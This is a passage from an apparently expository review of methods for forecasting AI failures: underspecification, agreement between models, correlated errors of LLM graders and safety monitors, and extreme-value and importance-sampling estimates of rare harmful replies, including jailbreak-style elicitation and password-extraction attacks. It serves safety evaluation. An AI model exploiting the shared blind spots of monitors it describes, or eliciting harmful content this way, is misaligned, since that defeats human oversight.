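The observer can still put limits on each treatment's success rate. With the second drug, B certainly works for types 1 and 2 and could work for anywhere from none to all of the other 60%, so its success rate is between 40% and 100%. A certainly works for type 2 and certainly fails for type 1, so its rate is between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so either treatment could be better.

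An observer can rule out a decision when the best result the data allow for it is worse than the worst result they allow for some alternative. In this example, the observer can rule out A if more than two-thirds of patients were already at the target level. Suppose the share was 90% instead of 40%, and within that group A still worked for half and B for everyone. Then B would succeed for at least 90% of all patients and A for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition for ruling out a decision is exact, meaning that whenever it fails, there are two internal models that fit all the data and lead to different decisions.

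Data from several environments help because they shrink the group that nobody has observed. Suppose the new environment sets every patient's blood pressure and diet to particular values. If half of the patients already have that blood pressure and half, independently, have that diet, then a quarter have both and three-quarters are unobserved. If an earlier trial put everyone on that diet, half of its patients had both, so the unobserved share falls to a half. For each decision, the observer can use the tightest limit from any of the environments.

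If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the data can't rule out any outcome. The change might move every patient to the blood pressure level they did not have before, and then no earlier result would apply to anyone. One treatment could work for everybody and the other for nobody, whatever happened in training. Knowing part of how it will change helps a little. If the system moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have the target blood pressure, up from 40%, the observer can show that B is at most about 55 percentage points worse than A for those patients, but this doesn't settle which treatment the system will choose.

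Weaker assumptions widen the ranges. With exact grounding, B could be at most 40 points worse than A for patients on the second drug. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be off by a total of ten percentage points, the maximum rises to 55 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's real goal relates to the one in the records, they again can't rule out anything from the data.

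These worst-case limits make no distinction between internal models that fit the data, however contrived. Training might strongly favour some of these models, which would make real AI systems more predictable than the theory guarantees. To check this, researchers have trained many networks that perform similarly in tests and then changed the conditions.

### Networks that match in tests and diverge outside them

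In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. On ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

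The same thing happened in systems closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two versions had almost equally well-calibrated probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

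All these networks are small by current standards. BiT, a larger classifier in the same study, was steadier on pixelated images, but its standard deviation of 0.8 points was still eight times as high as on ordinary photographs.

A growing spread between networks is a useful warning that conditions have changed, but it doesn't reliably show how wrong the networks are. The average copy of ResNet-50 lost 56 points of accuracy on pixelated images, more than twenty times the standard deviation between copies. The fifty copies had the same architecture and training data, and they shared most of their error.

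Disagreement about individual images is similarly limited, because it sets a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. When two classifiers label an image differently, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Their average error rate on ObjectNet therefore had to be at least 25%, but it was actually 74%.

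### When agreement does predict accuracy

For some shifts, though, disagreement and error are so closely related that researchers can calculate one from the other. The method builds on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's score on data like its training data against its score on data from a shifted distribution. They used a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

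For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and retested on newly gathered images of the same kind, the R² of the line was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. The models usually did worse after the shift, but by a predictable amount. This is consistent with the experiment on the fifty copies of ResNet-50, because Miller and colleagues compared good models with bad ones, while the fifty copies had nearly the same score before the shift. A line fitted to models with widely different scores is little help in predicting how models with nearly the same score will differ after the shift.

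To draw such a line, someone needs correct labels for data from the new conditions, which is often the very thing that is missing. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels, and plotted agreement before the shift against agreement after it. Where accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. A forecaster can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it for accuracy:

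$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before})+b$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, and *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the agreement line. For ImageNetV2, a set of photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, the slope is 0.972 and the intercept is −0.274. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit score of 0.706, which the line converts to 0.412, or 66% accuracy on the new photographs. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives 64%. On shifts where the relation holds, Baek and colleagues report average errors of two percentage points or less.

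| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The method fails most clearly on the tumour slides. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation in accuracy. But agreement between the models was scattered too, so a user with only unlabelled slides could have seen that the method did not apply. Few forecasting methods give such a warning, and I think this is a better reason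 to use the method than its accuracy.

Falling agreement can warn of falling accuracy only if the networks start to make different mistakes after the shift. Networks adapted from a single large pretrained model may not. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of creating variety among models adapted from one pretrained model: a random final layer, a different order of training examples, and a different subset of them. Only the random final layer worked reliably. With the other two, the models kept agreeing after the shift, so forecasts based on their agreement understated the loss of accuracy. On a shift to questions about Reddit posts, the average percentage error of the forecasts was 3.5% with random final layers, 9.6% with reordered examples and 13.9% with different subsets. Agreement also tracked accuracy in ensembles built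 from several pretrained language models.

Models may also agree on wrong answers because they learned the same shortcut, a misleading pattern in the training data. For example, classifiers that recognise cows by the grass behind them will all be wrong about a cow on a beach. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement lies above accuracy when the data contain such patterns, so forecasts based on agreement are too optimistic. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that the regularity in accuracy itself can break down when shortcuts occur together with wrong training labels. In its experiment with coloured digits, this happened when networks fitted the wrong labels exactly, and stopping training early prevented it.

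A more recent test on language models used a different method and also produced overly optimistic estimates. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tries to predict how well language models solve altered versions of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. One altered set changes surface details such as the numbers, and a harder one changes the logic of the problem. A standard estimate that corrects for the observed differences between old and new problems was too high for both sets, and more so for the harder one. When the study adds a large enough allowance for unobserved differences, the lower bound falls to the true score. But the data don't determine how large an allowance is plausible, so the user has to decide.

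Even where these methods work, they forecast average accuracy, and an error of two percentage points is far too large for rare outcomes. The company with the chatbot could forecast no dangerous replies and get 20,000 per million.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use language models to grade other models' replies, and it is natural to ask several graders and trust them when they agree. Some research groups have measured how often such models make the same mistake.

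Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 language models. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability each model gives to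 every option.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are tempting, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by comparing how often each pair of language models shares a wrong answer with how often the other models in the study converge on the same wrong answer to the same question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicts.

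Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They gave the models open-ended prompts and ran the replies through a file-compression program. If two models' replies compress much better together than separately, the models share patterns in how they write. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Sorting the pairs by how much their replies differed in meaning made almost no difference, with 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other. Someone who picks graders because their answers seem to express different views may therefore gain very little. However, the study measured an association and did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel safer.

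The best current evidence on graders comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested language models that judge which of two replies is better. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges by the usual formula for correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

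Part of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, they would account for about half of the apparent errors of a judge with 92% accuracy, and every good judge would share those errors. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for the ten weaker judges, the correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so bad labels affect their correlation much less than that of the leading models. I would therefore treat 0.56 as somewhat uncertain.

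Adding different judges helps, within limits. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their own. On a second set of questions, about the safety of replies, the leading judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

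A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority sometimes chose a different one.

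Agreement between models seems no more reliable for numerical estimates and forecasts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small language models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. Common shocks explain some of the models' correlation, but they affect people too, so they can't easily explain the whole gap.

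### All of them wrong at once

For rare outcomes, even the correlation between pairs of models is not enough to show how often all of them fail together. Suppose a company runs three monitors, each of which misses 1% of dangerous replies, and any two of them both miss 0.1%. These rates are the same whether all three never miss the same reply, because each pair has its own blind spot, or all three miss the same 0.1%, because they share a single blind spot.

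Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures it on 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems from a standard benchmark. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that this would happen on 2.1% to 2.3% of problems. The observed rate is based on only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap in this direction would be expected if every model fails a few problems for the same reason, which correlations between pairs cannot represent.

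A company that relies on several monitors should therefore measure directly how often they all miss the same dangerous reply. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this happens for fewer than one dangerous reply in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent dangerous replies, each caught by at least one monitor. The company's test of a million prompts produced no dangerous replies, so it would have to create them, and the result would apply only to real attacks that produce similar replies.

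### Disagreement as a sign of a hard question

Even if forecasts are more accurate when models agree, a small study of investment forecasts gives a reason to be careful about treating agreement as a sign of skill. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined 928 forecasts of price changes for 232 assets, mostly shares, made by a system that Ramdowar's company sells. Each forecast is the average of forecasts from seven "advisors", all versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions.

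Disagreement among the advisors was a sign of larger errors, but a forecast that used no advisors also did worse in the same cases. The advisors' average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they agreed most and 21.1 in the quarter where they agreed least. Ramdowar also scored a forecast that every price would stay the same, and its error rose from 9.9 to 21.2 points across the same four groups. The advisors disagreed more about volatile assets, which are harder for anyone to forecast. Overall, the advisors' average error was 15.2 points and that of the no-change forecast was 15.0.

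Recent price volatility was a better guide to which forecasts to trust than agreement among the advisors. Forecasts for the quarter of assets with the lowest recent volatility had an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter on which the advisors agreed most. That advantage almost disappears if one of the study's four periods is left out. The comparison with the no-change forecast is also a weak test of skill, because half of the advisors' forecasts were for a change of about three points or less, and a forecast that close to zero will have nearly the same error as a forecast of zero.

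Agreement about direction was also hard to interpret. When at least six of the seven advisors predicted the same direction, their average forecast had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when Ramdowar scored the most common direction instead of the average, accuracy when fewer agreed rose to 54%, and the apparent benefit of agreement disappeared.

The chatbot company could make the same comparison before relying on its graders. It might have people check only the replies the graders disagree on, assuming that verdicts are reliable when the graders agree. To test that assumption, it would also have people check some of the replies the graders agree on, and see whether agreement predicts the graders' mistakes better than a simpler measure, such as how unusual the prompt is. Replies to unusual prompts deserve the most checking when the graders agree,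 because a shared mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

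## Experiments in forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Two prompts can both get safe replies in a test even though one would produce a dangerous reply once in a hundred tries and the other once in a trillion. A test that records only whether each reply was dangerous can't distinguish them, and the rule of three uses only that information. If the chatbot company also measured how close each prompt came to producing a dangerous reply, it could try to forecast failures it has not yet seen.

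### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues built a forecasting model on this idea. They define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that the AI system's reply shows the behaviour in question. A tester can estimate *p* by sampling many replies to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one particular harmful sentence, the tester can find *p* with less computation by multiplying the probabilities that the AI system assigns to each successive piece of the sentence.

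The next step converts each *p* into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with *p* but squeezes very small probabilities together. A *p* of 10⁻²⁰ has a score of −3.8, while 10⁻⁶ scores −2.6, 1% scores −1.5 and 50% scores 0.4.

The forecaster then ranks the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top thousandth of all queries, the second highest marks the top two-thousandths, and so on. These fractions are estimates of the survival function *S*(*ψ*), the share of all queries that score above *ψ*. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of survival:

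$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

About one query in *n* scores higher than the point where *S* = 1/*n*. Solving for that score and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of −3 and an intercept of −11.41. For the one-in-1,000 query, ln *n* is 6.91, so the score is −1.50 and *p* is about 1.1%. For the one-in-100,000 query, ln *n* is 11.51, so the score is 0.03 and *p* is about 38%. The riskiest query in the test therefore nearly always gets a safe reply, but the riskiest query in a deployment a hundred times larger is forecast to get a dangerous reply more than a third of the time.

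Averaging *p* along the same line gives an expected rate of about 6.7 dangerous replies per 100,000 queries. If the company took one reply to each of its 1,000 test queries, it would have a 94% chance of seeing nothing dangerous, yet it should expect about seven dangerous replies in a deployment of 100,000 queries. More than four-fifths of those would come from queries riskier than the one-in-1,000 query, so the forecast depends mostly on the part of the line extrapolated beyond the test.

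### What extreme value theory requires

The case for extending the line comes from extreme value theory. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare its main result to the central limit theorem. Under weak conditions, the values of almost any familiar distribution above a high threshold *u* follow approximately the same family of curves:

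$$P(X>u+x\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Here *σ* sets the scale and *γ* sets the shape. A positive *γ* means a heavy tail, in which very large values are relatively common, and a negative *γ* means the values have an upper limit. When *γ* is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve *e*^(−*x*/*σ*), whose logarithm is a straight line.

Jones and colleagues assume that *γ* is zero for their scores, by analogy with language model training, where the error falls as a power of the effort spent. Sampling more queries is a kind of search for the riskiest one, so the *p* of the riskiest query found might improve in a similar way. The analogy is suggestive at best, and the main evidence for the straight line is how well it fits the data.

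A small change in *γ* can greatly change the forecast for very rare queries. If the line above is correct up to the one-in-100 query, but the tail beyond it has a *γ* of 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero, the forecast for the one-in-1,000 query changes from 1.1% to 1.7% or 0.8%, which would be hard to notice in a test. The forecast for the one-in-100,000 query changes from 38% to 70% or 16%. An estimate of *γ* from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test can't distinguish between these curves.

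Using more scores would reduce the noise but bring in queries that are not in the tail. Engelke and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. In theory, the tail eventually settles into one of these shapes, but the theory doesn't give the point where this happens, and a test of 100 queries may not reach it.

The theory also assumes that future extremes come from the same distribution as the sample, so it can help when scale increases but not when the mix of queries changes.

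### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had an AI system write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* in simulated deployments of up to 90,000 queries, and the chance of at least one harmful reply in deployments of up to 500,000. The main experiment covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of it, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence or of a key word in it.

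The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average size of each method's errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *p* in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
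| Share of queries with *p* above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest *p*, an average error of 1.7 means that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 50. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 but barely improved the log-normal fit. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. An underestimate can lead a company to release an unsafe system.

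Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest *p* came within a factor of ten of the truth, across all the test sizes, deployment sizes and AI systems in the main experiment. The better-known figure of 86%, which they give in their introduction and public summary, covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude and the average was still 1.7, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,500. Some of these large misses would be harmless in practice, because the probabilities in the experiment span tens of orders of magnitude and a company doesn't need to care whether a sentence has a chance of 10⁻²⁵ or 10⁻³⁰. But the average doesn't show how many of them were harmless.

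A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues came closer to measuring what a company wants to know. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for useful harmful content anywhere in the reply. Forecasts of the highest *p* were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because a hundred samples cannot measure very small probabilities. When the highest *p* was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

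They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and escaping human control, varying the instructions that set up the AI system as an assistant. The method's forecasts of the highest *p* were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Companies would most need a forecast when no instructions in the test had pushed *p* above 50%. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the log-normal fit.

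Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from a single pool of generated queries, so all these experiments keep the assumption that the two share a distribution. For the highest *p*, the largest jump was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. The forecasts of at least one harmful reply reached 500,000 queries, but those deployments were repeated draws from the same 100,000 queries. The chatbot company needs to forecast from a million queries to ten billion, a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues point out that a much larger deployment takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but it also has more chances to include a kind of query that the test missed.

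### Noise, curvature and missing inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out how such an omission affects the forecast. They divide the error in the forecast of the highest deployment score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G$$

*T* is noise from the particular queries that happened to be in the test and the deployment. Its distribution is the same for every AI system, apart from its scale. With ten scores, it tends to make the forecast too high, because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, when its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is one in 1,800. The line therefore reaches high scores too soon. This bias may help explain why only 34% of the forecasts in Jones and colleagues' main experiment were too low.

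The forecasts are very noisy even when the method works. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts from many different test sets roughly halved the error in predicting the share of queries above a threshold. A company with only one test set cannot reduce the noise this way.

The error *C* comes from curvature in the tail. The forecast is too low if the true tail is heavier than the line, because scores keep rising faster than forecast, and too high if the tail is lighter. A larger test can reduce this error by reaching further into the tail, but for some distributions the tail never becomes straight.

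*G* appears when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million is of this kind. The chatbot company's million test prompts have a 1% chance of including one, while the ten billion prompts from its users will include about a hundred. The test and deployment prompts still come from the same distribution, so the assumption made by Jones and colleagues holds, but the ten highest test scores give no information about the risky prompts.

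Forecasts for prompts from real conversations had the kind of error expected from *C* and *G*. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

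The queries may explain the contrast with the earlier success. Jones and colleagues generated the queries about each substance from a single template, while real users write about many subjects in many styles, so a small test is more likely to miss a rare kind of prompt. A heavy tail could also explain the result, and the underprediction alone doesn't show which was responsible. The behaviour was mild and the prompts came from one collection, but the company's own traffic is probably more like WildChat than like templated queries.

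Forecast errors grow when the mix of prompts changes between testing and deployment. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small language model never to reveal a password and then tried to extract it with several families of attack prompts. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

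They also prove that no general measure of similarity will rule out such errors. Even if two distributions are extremely close by two standard measures, the gap between their worst cases can be arbitrarily large in a large enough deployment. For example, adding one prompt of a new kind per billion hardly changes the distribution, but ten billion prompts will include about ten of the new kind.

### Training an AI system to be forecastable

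If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting model given only common inputs can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the AI system rather than the forecasting model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and adjust the AI system to reduce it.

In the password experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training, so the typical error fell about eightfold. Training the AI system only to reduce leaks cut the squared error by a factor of less than six, as did correcting the forecast afterwards.

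A second experiment used an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps, which appeared in about 0.15% of layouts. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to earn more reward did just as well, reducing it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a statistical correction to both forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

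This training can also make an AI system more predictable by making it more dangerous. In an early version of the password experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score. The highest chance of a leak then fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, so there was little left to forecast.

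A gentler version of the training keeps the AI system close to the original but improves the forecasts less. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password experiment and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held back from training.

Training a model to lower a risk score can also make the score less reliable. The score covered only the first piece of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where the leak came only after the first piece, and in none after training.

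The method also worked when test and deployment prompts came from different families, cutting the squared error by a factor of 59, but it needed training examples from the deployment families. A company that expects entirely new attacks would not have such examples. The largest model in these training experiments also had only eight billion parameters.

### Making rare failures common

All the forecasts above start from *p*, and sampling replies until a dangerous one turns up is expensive when *p* is small. Importance sampling solves this by making failures common and then correcting for the change. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an outcome *x* under the original distribution and *g*(*x*) its probability under an altered one. The tester samples from *g* and gives each failure a weight of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*):

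$$P(\text{failure})=E_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ is a failure}]\right]$$

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to some prompt once in a million times, and an altered version gives each dangerous reply 100,000 times as often. A thousand samples from the altered version will contain about a hundred dangerous replies. Each has a weight of one in 100,000, so the estimated rate for the original chatbot is one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Sampling the original directly would take more than 100 million replies to be as precise.

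The method works poorly for failures that the altered version rarely produces. Suppose the original chatbot also gives a second kind of dangerous reply, with a chance of one in 100,000, which the alteration happens to reduce to one in ten million. In 9,999 out of 10,000 experiments, the thousand samples will contain no example of it, and the estimate will be about eleven times too low. In the remaining experiment, a single example with a weight of 100 will push the estimate above 10%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every one is far too low, and the hundred or so failures of the first kind in each experiment make the estimate look reliable.

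*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates research on rare inputs from research on rare replies to a given input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare inputs. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would lead to a chosen output, using small language models with one to four layers, set to always give the same output for the same input. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

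Two versions of importance sampling, which favoured inputs likely to produce the chosen output, did best. A third method split the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method also did better than direct sampling.

The two approaches fail in different ways. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets it often finds none, so its estimate falls to zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a cryptographic hash function, where the probability of a chosen output is easy to calculate but finding an input that produces it is infeasible. The method based on internal activity needs no such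 search, but it treats uncorrelated parts of that activity as independent, which they may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that the resulting errors are mainly overestimates of the probability of rare events.

Neither approach is ready for the chatbot company to use. Wu and Hilton knew the exact probability of each input because they built their inputs from independently chosen pieces of text, but nobody knows the exact probability that a user will type a given prompt. They also studied outputs only one piece long, whereas a dangerous reply may be several paragraphs long.

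### Rare replies to a fixed query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole replies. The researchers first sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable reply to each, but when it gave 10,000 random replies to each, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests.

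Angell and colleagues estimate the probabilities with fewer samples by creating an unsafe version of each model. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. They then mix the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original partway through the reply, so that the replies stay close to what the original might write, and search for the combination that should give the most precise estimates. The results matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

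The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on a closed system. It also relies on another AI system to decide which replies are harmful, and the estimate leaves out any harmful reply that this system misses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples only from the original model and regularly shifts effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This still depends on recognising such replies from their beginnings.

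*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from statistical physics. The method cuts a reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule that favours extreme replies then determines whether to keep the new version. Repeating this while varying how strongly the rule favours extreme replies produces samples all along the tail of the distribution, and a final calculation converts them into probabilities under the original model.

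Dorman and colleagues tested their rare-event method on a very small model trained to write children's stories, to estimate how often it would produce text that was very hard to read. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, eight million generations were enough to reach text with properties expected once in a hundred trillion samples. Doubling the run length changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

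The samples also showed that much of the rare text was a single syllable repeated dozens of times, which the readability formula rated as very difficult. A company that knew only the probability might have expected sophisticated prose and built the wrong filter.

This approach needs a score that rises gradually as a reply approaches failure. A readability score does this, but many dangerous behaviours are either present or absent, so the method can't be used on them until someone finds a suitable substitute score. Dorman and colleagues also worked with fixed prompts and short completions, so their estimates don't measure how often users will send a risky prompt.

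The next table compares the four main approaches by how rare an event each study could check against direct sampling.

| Study | What it estimates | Rarest event checked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Risk of the worst query in a deployment | One query in 90,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | Share of inputs that lead to a chosen output | One input in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful reply to one query | About one reply in 10,000 |
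| Dorman and colleagues | Chance of extreme text after one prompt | About one text in a million |

Estimates below these levels depend on the method's assumptions. For one request, Angell and colleagues give Phi-4, a Microsoft model, a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², but no one could generate enough replies to check it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero, probably because the 1,000 samples contained no harmful reply.

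Schwarzer and Niekum point out that methods that cause many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Testers can keep a harmful paragraph on their own computers, but an agent with access to real systems could do damage before anyone calculates the failure's weight.

### From one query to a deployment

The two kinds of method can be combined, with importance sampling estimating *p* for each test query and extreme value theory extending the results to queries outside the test. Combining them removes a weakness in the work of Jones and colleagues, who mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence and so missed other sentences with the same meaning.

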